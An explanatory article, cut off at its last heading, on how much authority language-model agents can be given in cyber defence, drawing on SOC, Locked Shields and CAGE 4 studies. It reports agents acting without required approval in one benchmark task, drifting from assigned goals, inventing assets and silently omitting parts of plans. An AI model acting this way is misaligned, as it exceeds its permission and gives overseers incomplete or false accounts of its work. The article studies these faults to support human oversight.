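# Human oversight of language-model agents in cyber defence: which decisions still need a person, and why

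## The decisions in cyber defence and the ways to divide them between people and agents

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of an organisation's computers, accounts and data, and limiting the damage when they get in. In larger organisations, most of this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems, examines alerts and responds to attacks. Monitoring software produces far more alerts than this team can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

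Vendors and SOCs have therefore begun to pass some of the work to language-model agents. A language-model agent, or agent for short, is a program in which a large language model chooses steps and calls tools, such as a log search, to reach a goal. Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and agents so that each depends on and checks the other's work. People disagree about how to divide the work, and the answer depends largely on the decision being made. Requiring a person to approve everything slows the defence, and the person may approve without looking. If an agent acts alone, it can make a mistake that nobody notices.

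### One intrusion and its decisions

In an invented case, an attacker gets the password of a payroll clerk at a regional hospital and logs in at two in the morning.

The hospital made one important decision months earlier, when it chose what to protect first and who would protect it. It had patient records, a pharmacy system and a payroll server, but only a handful of analysts. According to Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026), the most important decisions for the leader of a defensive operation are which assets and capabilities to prioritise and how to allocate resources to them. If the hospital spent its monitoring budget on patient records, an intruder on the payroll server can do more before anyone notices.

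The login sets off an alert because it comes from an unfamiliar country at an odd hour. Alert triage is the choice between closing an alert as harmless and passing it on for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that most of a SOC's alert volume ends at this stage. The right choice may depend on facts that no log contains, such as whether the clerk is on holiday abroad. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) observes that human analysts consider business needs, the nature of the users, legal duties and even the political situation before they act on an alert, and that conventional SOC tools capture this context badly.

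If the alert goes forward, an investigator must work out how the attacker got the password, which machines the account reached and whether the attacker took any data. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attack that starts with a deceptive email, continues with credential theft and movement between machines, and ends with the removal of data. Different tools detect different steps, and each alert may look unremarkable on its own, so the investigator can recognise the attack only from the sequence.

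Someone then has to decide how to contain the attack, which means limiting it while it is under way, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Disabling the clerk's account causes little disruption, and the help desk can undo it in minutes. Isolating the payroll server two days before payday stops the attacker but also prevents everyone's wages from being paid. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) cites public advisories that disagree about how to contain ransomware. Some recommend shutting the machine down immediately, while others recommend disconnecting it from the network first. Shutting a machine down erases its memory, which may hold decryption keys.

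Recovery and reporting come last. The hospital restores its systems and decides what to tell staff, regulators and police. At some point, a responsible person declares the incident over.

Some mistakes along this chain come to light much sooner than others. A user whose account is wrongly disabled will call to complain the next morning, but a wrongly closed alert prompts no complaint, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

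### How agents differ from older automation

SOCs automated parts of this chain long before language models. Their platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) run playbooks, which are response procedures made up of fixed conditional steps. For example, a playbook might block a login from a blocklisted address and open a ticket. Playbooks are predictable but of little use in cases their writers did not foresee. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes scripted tools, which execute predefined patterns, from agents, which reason about their approach and adjust it as they go.

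In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built an agent for investigating incidents, and its design is typical. The model receives a description of the incident, the evidence files and a question. It writes a short line of reasoning and a command for an analysis tool, such as one that reads recorded network traffic, and the program runs the command. The model then condenses the output into key findings, which it uses in the next round of reasoning. The loop ends when the model answers, stops without an answer or runs out of turns.

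In the hospital case, an agent might first list the clerk's logins over the past month, find an odd one, and then list the machines reached during that session. No programmer wrote the second step in advance. This flexibility makes the agent useful against unfamiliar attacks, but it also means nobody has tested that exact sequence of steps before it runs.

### Hallucination, run-to-run variation and loss of focus

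A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that its evidence does not support. The hospital's agent might report that the clerk's account copied the staff database when no log records this. Jajodia and colleagues tested eleven models and found that fabricated answers were among the three main causes of failure for only three of the weaker models. The two best models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, failed mostly because of faulty commands and early errors that spoiled later answers. GPT-5 still gave confident wrong answers to 15% of the questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 11%. A confident wrong answer looks much the same to an analyst whatever its cause.

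Run-to-run variation means that an agent can give different answers when it repeats the same task. It might close the alert about the clerk's login in one run and escalate it in the next, on identical data. Albanese and colleagues contrast this with the deterministic tools analysts are used to. Jajodia and colleagues suppressed randomness as far as the settings allowed and ran each task three times with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores stayed fairly steady overall, but GPT-4o's varied more on medium and hard tasks. The models did not always use the same commands for similar questions, and one bad command could change the outcome.

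*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why long tasks are especially prone to this, after two customers of a scanning tool got different numbers of findings from unchanged code. Suppose a run contains *L* decisions, and no single decision has more than a probability *k* of coming out the same way twice. Two runs then match at every step with a probability of at most *k* to the power *L*. With 50 decisions and *k* at 98%, that is about 36%. Two runs can of course take different routes to the same verdict. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) separates differences in the final output from differences in tool calls or reasoning, and for triage it is the output that settles the alert's fate. (An answer that changes because somebody reworded the question is a separate weakness, prompt sensitivity, which Sleeba C and Nath count as a significant risk.)

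Loss of focus means that an agent with more material to deal with drifts from its original objective towards details. For example, an agent asked whether the intruder still has access spends its turns cataloguing the clerk's old failed logins. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for a closely related fault, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal even though each action may be reasonable on its own.

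Jajodia and colleagues gave agents questions about an incident either one at a time or all at once. When the questions came all at once, GPT-5's score on network evidence fell from 88.4% to 74.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on memory evidence fell from 70.0% to 45.9%. The researchers attribute this to the agent fixing on one question and overlooking the rest. That is plausible, but the scores alone cannot rule out other effects of a longer input. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform.

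A supervisor may find it hard to tell whether an agent has changed its plan because the evidence changed or because it has lost focus. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

With a human in the loop, the agent proposes a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. With no human, the agent acts and people hear about it afterwards, if at all. For the clerk's account, an analyst in the first case approves the decision before the account is disabled. In the second, the analyst sees the account disabled and can restore it, and in the third, the analyst reads about it in next month's audit. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*,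 thinks most disputes about "human oversight" come from confusing approval of each action with supervision within limits that a person set beforehand.

Mohsin and colleagues propose a finer scale for SOCs, inspired by the standard levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Takes no decisions or actions | Handle every alert and response | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks addresses by hand |
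| 1: assisted | Scores alerts and recommends steps | Decide and act | An analyst reviews the high-scoring alerts and resets a password |
| 2: semi-autonomous | Prepares responses and waits before critical ones | Approve or reject | Isolation of a critical server waits for confirmation |
| 3: conditionally autonomous | Carries out defined tasks alone | Supervise, and step in for exceptions | The agent removes phishing emails and isolates compromised computers |
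| 4: fully autonomous | Runs the whole response, including recovery and reports | Audit and set policy | The agent contains ransomware and starts the recovery |

Mohsin and colleagues put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the title of Level 3 but describe its analysts as on the loop. They class Level 2 as on the loop, although its critical actions wait for approval. If we classify the levels by who must act before a decision takes effect, Level 2 is in the loop and Level 3 is on the loop.

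Nothing about a model's ability fixes its level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a SOC can keep a very strong model at Level 1. What should the choice rest on, then? Mohsin and colleagues offer a formula:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *A* is autonomy, *C* the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Human involvement is 1 − *A*. The formula reflects the idea that trust should grow before autonomy does. But when trust reaches 1, autonomy also reaches 1, however great the risk, so a fully trusted agent could act on the payroll server without any human involvement.

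Ghanem starts from the action instead and asks how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how fast the decision must be made, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can shape the inputs. Reversibility matters most. Under this rule, the hospital's agent could isolate a live server with a person on the loop if the hospital has tested automatic restoration, but would need approval each time if it has not. For attacks that move too fast for anyone to approve each response, an accountable person can authorise a class of reversible actions in advance. People always keep some decisions, including changing the agent's limits, accepting the remaining risk and signing off an incident.

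That seems the better starting point, because it bases the person's role on the damage a mistake could do. Either way, approval protects the hospital only if the approver checks what they are approving. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make Level 2 work like Level 3 in practice.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Triage can go wrong in two directions. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack judged harmless. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity judged to be an attack. Suppose the hospital's agent sorts 1,000 alerts, of which ten come from real attacks:

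| | Agent escalates | Agent closes |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 8 | 2 (missed attacks) |
| Harmless activity | 20 (false alarms) | 970 |

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real, which is 8 of 28, or 29%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent escalates, which is 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.42 here. Accuracy is almost useless for this job because an agent that closed every alert would be right on 99% of them, while this agent is right on 97.8%.

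Results from small tests also call for caution. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares fixed rules with an agent on six synthetic alerts. Both had perfect precision, but recall was 0.75 for the rules and 1.0 for the agent. With only six alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean that the rules caught three of four real threats, so the agent caught one more than the rules did.

Real attacks are also much rarer than in the invented table. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. At that rate, an agent that mistook just 1% of harmless alerts for attacks would raise about 100 false alarms for every alert linked to a real attack.

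F1 gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight, but a SOC should not. A second agent that caught all ten attacks in the table but raised 28 false alarms would also have an F1 of about 0.42, slightly lower than the first agent's. Yet the hospital would avoid two more intrusions in exchange for eight more wasted checks. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time only until the analyst sees that nothing is wrong. If the agent closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may ever look at it again, and the attacker keeps whatever access the alert would have revealed. Ndichu and colleagues call the potential damage from a suppressed real threat unbounded. They recommend that designers first set a tolerable rate of missed attacks, typically below 2% in production systems, and only then remove as many harmless alerts as possible.

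False alarms also do harm. Analysts who face a stream of them start to skim by severity score or suppress whole categories of alert, and then they miss attacks themselves. The alternative to an agent that closes alerts is often a tired analyst or no review at all.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications on AI alert screening, 87 of them in depth, and concluded that the evidence does not yet justify leaving a SOC's security-critical decisions entirely to AI. They reached this conclusion mainly because evidence is lacking. Only nine of the 87 studies used real SOC alerts or a working deployment, and members of the survey team co-wrote four of those nine. Two of the nine involved language models, but in both, analysts were using the model as an assistant, so the results do not show how an agent would perform alone. The literature search ended in April 2026, and much of the reviewed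 work concerns older machine learning.

Ghanem is more willing to give agents autonomy, and lists alert triage among the tasks that already justify more of it, partly because the volume of alerts turns human review into rubber-stamping. But the triage work that Ghanem would hand over completely is adding context to alerts, merging duplicates and ranking what is left, so an analyst can still find the alerts ranked lowest.

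## Planning a defence: agents compared with the teams of Locked Shields 2025

The hospital began by deciding what to protect first and how many people to assign to the job. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen tested how well agents make such decisions, using a planning task that 17 teams of human experts had already done.

The task came from Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which more than 4,000 people from 41 nations defended a fictional country's military systems and critical infrastructure against cyber attacks. Every defending team received the same scenario, rules of engagement and operations order (the document that sets out the mission). Sarjakivi led the Finnish team that won the exercise in 2022.

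### Five agents, three models and 15 plans

The researchers built five agents, each more elaborate than the last. Agent 1 had a simple prompt, and Agent 2 had a fuller one based on published prompting advice. Agent 3 could also search a store of documents and add the passages it found to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation). For Agent 4, they also added background material to the model's standing instructions by hand. Agent 5 had all of this plus a war-gaming tool, which looked for weaknesses in a draft plan so that the agent could improve it.

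Each agent ran on three models. GPT-5 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time and ran on central servers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open model that a team with the right hardware can run offline, which matters when the plans are secret. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model from a Chinese company. Because the answers differed from run to run, the researchers ran each combination three times and kept the most comprehensive and coherent response. This left 15 plans for analysis from 45 runs.

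The researchers could not get the human teams' plans, so they extracted the main decisions from after-action reports, in which most teams had explained their approach, and compared these with the agents' decisions. Three experts then scored the agents' plans from 1 to 10. All three had led their country's team at Locked Shields and written its plan. They also judged whether each agent's plan was executable, prioritised reasonable assets and had reasonable staffing, answering yes (1), partially (0.5) or no (0) for each.

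### What to protect, and with how many people

Agent 4 did best, with 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for executability. The 80% is probably rounded, since three answers of this kind cannot average exactly 80%, while two yeses and a "partially" average 83%. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek-R1.

Agent 4 with GPT-5 scored 100% on what to protect, meaning that every expert answered yes. Every other agent invented some of the things to be defended, left some out, or did both. Sarjakivi and Moilanen mention that agents can make things up to fill every cell of a table. Yet their summary of good prompting recommends asking for tables, because a table makes the model complete every field. A planner who follows that advice should expect some of the fields to be invented.

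An invented asset does harm even if no attacker targets it, because a defender who prepares to guard a non-existent server has fewer hours for the real ones. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) counts an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task, such as patching a flaw that does not exist. This is broader than defining a hallucination as a false statement, since it also covers shutting down a real machine unrelated to the incident. Preparing to guard a non-existent server counts under either definition.

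The agents did much worse on staffing. Their teams were on average 85% smaller than the real teams. Sarjakivi and Moilanen offer two partial explanations. One is that the models learned from historical data, while the number of team members in the exercise has grown more than tenfold in ten years. The other is that outside factors, such as the economy and the availability of specialists, may have shaped the human teams.

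The first explanation would produce a gap of about the right size, because a team a tenth as large as today's would be 90% smaller. But the researchers did not test it, though they could have given an agent the previous year's headcounts and checked whether the gap closed. The second explanation is harder to follow, since a shortage of specialists should make real teams smaller and so narrow the gap. It works only if nations send extra people for reasons other than winning, such as training them.

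The average human team may have been larger than it needed to be. High-performing teams had 23% fewer participants than average, and the researchers conclude that more specialists do not guarantee success. This doesn't justify the agents' numbers, because the high-performing teams still had about five times as many people as the agents planned for. It also doesn't show that cutting a team would improve it, since the high-performing teams may have had more experienced people.

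The agents also organised their teams differently. Only a third of their plans used a matrix structure or built teams around the capabilities to be defended, which was the most common approach in the exercise. Over 93% of the plans had a flat hierarchy, while more than 81% of the real teams had operations leaders between the commander and the squad leaders. As the researchers point out, larger organisations usually need more layers, so the plans' small headcounts may partly explain their flat structures.

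### How Agent 5 lost the list

Agent 5 should have done best, as it had everything Agent 4 had and a critic as well. Its failure went as follows.

1. Agent 4 produced a plan with a list of the capabilities to defend.
2. The researchers gave that plan to Agent 5 to war-game and improve. In their design, the war-gaming tool compares a plan with alternatives and with plans from past operations, then projects how the enemy would respond to each planned activity.
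3. Agent 5 concentrated on technical details, some of them hallucinated.
4. Its revised plan no longer contained the complete list.

In the hospital, the draft plan might name patient records, the pharmacy system and the payroll server. In the war game, ransomware hits the pharmacy system, and the agent responds with a page of advice about pharmacy backups, which mentions a backup server the hospital doesn't own. It also drops the payroll server from the plan. A manager who reads only the new version sees a more detailed plan and has no reason to think anything is missing.

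Sarjakivi and Moilanen assume the cause was too much context and loss of focus on the original task, but they did not test this. Their guess was reasonable, since *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that models lose track of earlier material in long inputs and that defenders could miss threats scattered through large volumes of harmless data.

But the amount of context cannot be the whole explanation, because Agent 4 also had more material than Agents 1 to 3 and did better than they did. The researchers credit careful selection, as they attached only the relevant data. Agent 5 also received criticism, which came with the new task of finding and fixing weaknesses. An agent with that task may write about the weaknesses and drop the parts that had none. It may also lose content because it writes the whole document out again.

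An experiment like the one in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) could separate these explanations. In that design, an agent carries out the same operations over the same number of turns, once with its full history and once with a shortened one, so any difference comes from the length of the context. For Agent 5, the researchers could have replaced the war-game output with irrelevant text of equal length, or let the agent append its criticisms while a program kept the list unchanged.

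### Does the study support human oversight?

Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that agents can significantly speed up planning but are not ready to run defensive operations autonomously. They want people to verify the plans, especially the staffing. This advice is probably right, though some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks and some is stronger.

The published scores count only the best of three runs and exclude the 30 discarded responses, so they hide the variation between runs and overstate how well an agent performs alone. If an agent has an even chance of producing a complete asset list in each of three independent runs, at least one list will be complete 87.5% of the time, but all three will be complete only 12.5% of the time. The researchers say that inconsistency between runs stayed high throughout, but they give no figures for it.

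The results better represent an agent working with a person than one working alone. People chose the background material for Agent 4, read three responses and picked the best. The perfect score for prioritisation is therefore a result of human-machine teaming, not of an unsupervised agent.

The experts scored only the agents' plans, so nobody knows whether a typical national team's plan would have got more than 7 out of 10. Neither phase of the study measured time, so the claim about speed rests on the obvious fact that a model writes a plan faster than a staff does. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the plan.

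Three experts is a small panel, and experts disagree about plans. The researchers describe the three as relatively cohesive but give no measure of their agreement. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four credentialed military planners graded parts of plans against narrow pass-or-fail requirements, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Scoring a whole plan out of 10 depends far more on personal judgement than grading against such requirements.

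Sarjakivi and Moilanen acknowledge that no single right plan exists. This weakens the staffing result, because a difference from the average is not necessarily an error. It weakens the result on assets much less, because including a server that isn't part of the exercise is a mistake in any plan.

The study shows that agents make mistakes a person should catch. Perhaps its largest gap is that it did not test whether reviewers would catch them, for example by giving them a plan with a missing asset. The plans also came from models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may not have the same faults.

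### Plans by newer models

The closest comparison comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis, the step in which a military staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The test used ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for what the models' briefs should contain or avoid, and a model graded the briefs against them.

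The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Models met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that needed a judgement not stated in any document. They did well on constraints (72%) and badly on the analysis of forces and resources (41%). Resourcing therefore still seems to be a weak point a year after Locked Shields, although the 41% covers more than headcount.

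About six in ten failures were plain omissions. The researchers observe that such a brief contains no wrong sentence for a reader to detect. Agent 5's plan presents the same difficulty. Briefs also contained between three and five of the wrong moves on the experts' list, such as treating a moderately confident claim as confirmed fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief, but came only fifth on coverage, so a model that is careful about what it asserts can still leave a lot out.

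Unsupported or incorrect content accounted for only 1.6% of the failures to meet a requirement, but this is poor evidence about whether newer models still invent things. The grading model had no access to the source documents, so an invented asset would go unnoticed unless one of the experts' requirements happened to cover it. The benchmark is good evidence that omission remains a problem. It has no human-written briefs for comparison, and it gave each model a single prompt with a 3,000-word limit, whereas an agent could have worked in steps.

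Carnegie Mellon describes a project called Aegis-4 that divides defensive planning among four agents, with tasks ranging from describing the environment to checking that sensors are in the right places. The project tests whether the agents can do this work reliably under human oversight.

### Run-to-run variation in 2026

Current models' results still vary a great deal from run to run on tasks that require judgement. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated organisation for a working day and gave them 100 everyday tasks that were technically easy but depended on other people. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-run pass rate of 68.2%. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three, so on about a third of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

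One task shows why selecting the best run misleads. The agent plays a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser's show. It may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one run and made the offer too early in the other two. Under the Locked Shields method, only the successful run would be analysed, so the results would omit the unauthorised offers.

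These figures probably exaggerate how often agents fail at ordinary work, because every task in the final set was one that at least one of four models had failed during development. When 54 professionals did the same working days, the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion. An agent's inconsistency alone therefore does not show that a person should take over the decision. A SOC would also need to know how often its own planners make mistakes.

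Averages can hide this kind of variation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of a set of engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score, which moved by only about 0.4 points between runs, but its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. Good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out. This averaging doesn't help a SOC leader, who has only one network to defend.

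Results on routine work now barely vary from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully completed 42 of them every time and never fully completed six, so the result changed on only two.

| Source | Model | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, office work | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% |
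| *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineering | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineering | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |
| *cua-speedrun*, routine computer use | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 44 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

Based on the two engineering rows, Claude Opus 5.5's wider reach is more useful when a planner can generate several drafts and tell which is best, while GPT-6 Astra's consistency is more useful when the first draft takes effect without review. Human review therefore affects which model a SOC should choose as well as how safe the result is.

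Models are somewhat inconsistent even on very simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a planner working only with text should do better.

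Three runs may also be too few to measure variation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 when the test was repeated later. The researchers could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or the first three runs had understated its variation. Either way, an agent that a SOC tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

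It is unclear whether better models are more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on open-ended tasks. By contrast, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) found that the stronger of two models varied less on one narrow engineering task.

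Some of this variation is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered, which had no clear link to success. However, agents with stable tool sequences were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with unstable ones. A planner could similarly ignore differences in wording between plans and compare the asset lists from several runs. Any differences between the lists would show which assets to check.

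### Distraction in 2026

The findings on long inputs are more mixed. Length alone seems to reduce accuracy less than it once did, at least for some models. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), lengthening the input from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy for GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. But *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and made least use of evidence in the middle of the input.

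The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. *LEAPS* (2026) found that as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models remained fairly good at recalling a fact but got steadily worse at tracking things that change. Revising a defence plan is closer to the second task. In long searches, too, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before they reached their context limits.

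The content of the extra text may matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), the worst losses came from statements that gave a rival answer to the question. A single such statement multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. All five models in that experiment were tiny by current standards, so the effect may differ in size in larger models. Still, this explanation would fit Agent 5, whose input contained both the original assets and partly invented details about them.

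Developers can train a model to handle irrelevant documents better. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that such documents lowered one model's scores by 30–40%, and that training on examples containing them cut the drop to 10%.

Agent 5 had to revise a document, which none of these experiments tested. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied a more similar task in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They asked 19 models to make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting a ledger into separate files and merging them again. A perfect editor would return the original document. After 20 edits, three of the best models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The damage was worse with larger documents and when distracting files were present.

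The test included two of the Locked Shields models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b. After a single edit and its reversal, GPT-5 scored 91.5% for similarity to the original and gpt-oss-120b scored 73.1%. After 20 edits, their scores had fallen to 48.3% and 19.2%. Because both models lost content during ordinary rewriting, it is quite plausible that Agent 5 lost part of the asset list the same way, although the experiment used different documents and cannot confirm this.

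Another possibility is that agents pick up bad habits from earlier work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund while messages urged them to favour the environment instead. All the newer models kept to the goal when they worked alone. When they took over from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted from the goal, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a simulated emergency room, nearly all the newer models recovered from inherited drift. The parallel with Agent 5 is imperfect because the work it inherited was good, but a SOC that chains agents together should still check what one passes to the next.

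Criticism can help when the result can be verified. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), three rounds of diagnosis and revision raised the share of successful plans from 81.67% to 90.83% on formal planning problems, where a plan either works or doesn't. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that without such a test, a model revising its own answers gained almost nothing after the first pass. It recommends independent attempts or outside verification instead.

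On this evidence, current models still vary from run to run, though less on routine tasks, and still lose focus, though less from length alone. Hallucination in plans is harder to judge because the best recent benchmark was not built to find invented assets. Omission clearly persists, and it is the fault reviewers are least likely to notice when they read the plan.

### When to delegate a planning decision

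Sarjakivi and Moilanen compare delegating to an agent with delegating to a junior colleague. A leader should ask how much error and delay the decision can tolerate, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and whether safeguards could prevent or limit that harm. The answers depend on the situation, so Sarjakivi and Moilanen describe autonomy as a slider that an experienced person keeps adjusting. For example, an agent might draft a plan on its own in a quiet week but need approval for the same plan during an attack.

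This overlaps with Ghanem's test but leaves out whether an attacker can shape the agent's inputs. Sarjakivi and Moilanen cover such attacks in their advice on safeguards.

The criterion favours human approval of the hospital's asset list. Leaving out a payroll server could be very harmful, and the omission may go unnoticed until an intruder finds the server. Delay does little harm because the hospital makes the plan months ahead, so the usual objection that human review is too slow has very little force here.

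The objection that people approve too readily is stronger, because a manager who reads a polished plan will probably see nothing wrong with it. The hospital can guard against this by having someone list the essential systems before opening the agent's plan, or by having a simple program compare the plan with the equipment inventory. Having a second agent review the plan is a less certain safeguard. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade other agents' work without the list of specific checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs.

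Staffing decisions can also wait, but they are harder to check. The hospital can compare the asset list with its inventory, but it has no similar reference for the right number of analysts. An agent can usefully propose several team structures and give the arguments for each. The person deciding has to know the budget, which specialists are available and how the last incident went, and should treat the agent's headcount as a guess.

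The comparison with a junior colleague fails in one respect. A manager learns over months what a junior can handle, and can expect the junior to be about as capable the next day. An agent may do a task well once and badly the next time, so one good plan is weak grounds for giving it more freedom. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with the agent's autonomy, and that an organisation could set minimum levels of consistency before an agent leaves a trial. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own. To apply this, the hospital would run the planning agent many times on a network the hospital knows well, and count how often the payroll server is missing from the list.

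## Defending a simulated network: how much authority an agent can be given

The hospital can take a week to check a plan, but during an attack its agents might face thousands of small decisions in an hour, too many for an analyst to approve. In a simulation, researchers can let agents make such decisions alone without endangering anyone. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents full control over defending a simulated computer network. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) varied how much control agents had in a game about guarding an area against drones. Nobody approved or reversed the agents' decisions in either study, so the results show how agents behave alone but not whether a person's check would have worked.

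### The CAGE 4 network and its scores

CAGE Challenge 4 is an open competition for programs that defend a network, and it runs on a simulator called CybORG. The simulated organisation has a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. Five defending agents share the work, and each sees only its own part of the network. Simulated users work on the same machines, and occasionally one falls for a phishing email and lets the attacker in somewhere new. The defenders can take these actions:

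| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Analyse | Examines a computer for signs of an attack |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a decoy to expose the attacker |
| Remove | Ends malicious processes on a computer |
| Restore | Wipes and rebuilds a computer, which is out of use meanwhile |
| Block or allow traffic | Closes or reopens the connection to a zone |

The team loses points whenever users cannot work or reach a service, whether the attacker or a defender caused the disruption. It loses no points for an intruder who disrupts nothing. All scores are therefore negative, and those closer to zero are better.

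Castro and colleagues compared language-model agents with defenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. The trained defenders were the researchers' own version of KEEP, one of the best competition entries. Each team played two 500-step episodes against each of several attackers. The trained team scored −493 on average, and a team running on GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547. Runs averaged 45 seconds for the trained team and 78 minutes for the language-model team.

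The language models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are out of date. One result still matters because it concerns the scoring as much as the models. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting critical services, the language-model team scored worse than having no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues blame the scoring, which ignores how much control the attacker has gained over the network. That criticism is fair, but the simulated network did lose service. Similarly, if a hospital's agent cut off the pharmacy system to stop an intruder, staff would still be unable to use it.

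### What the agents misread

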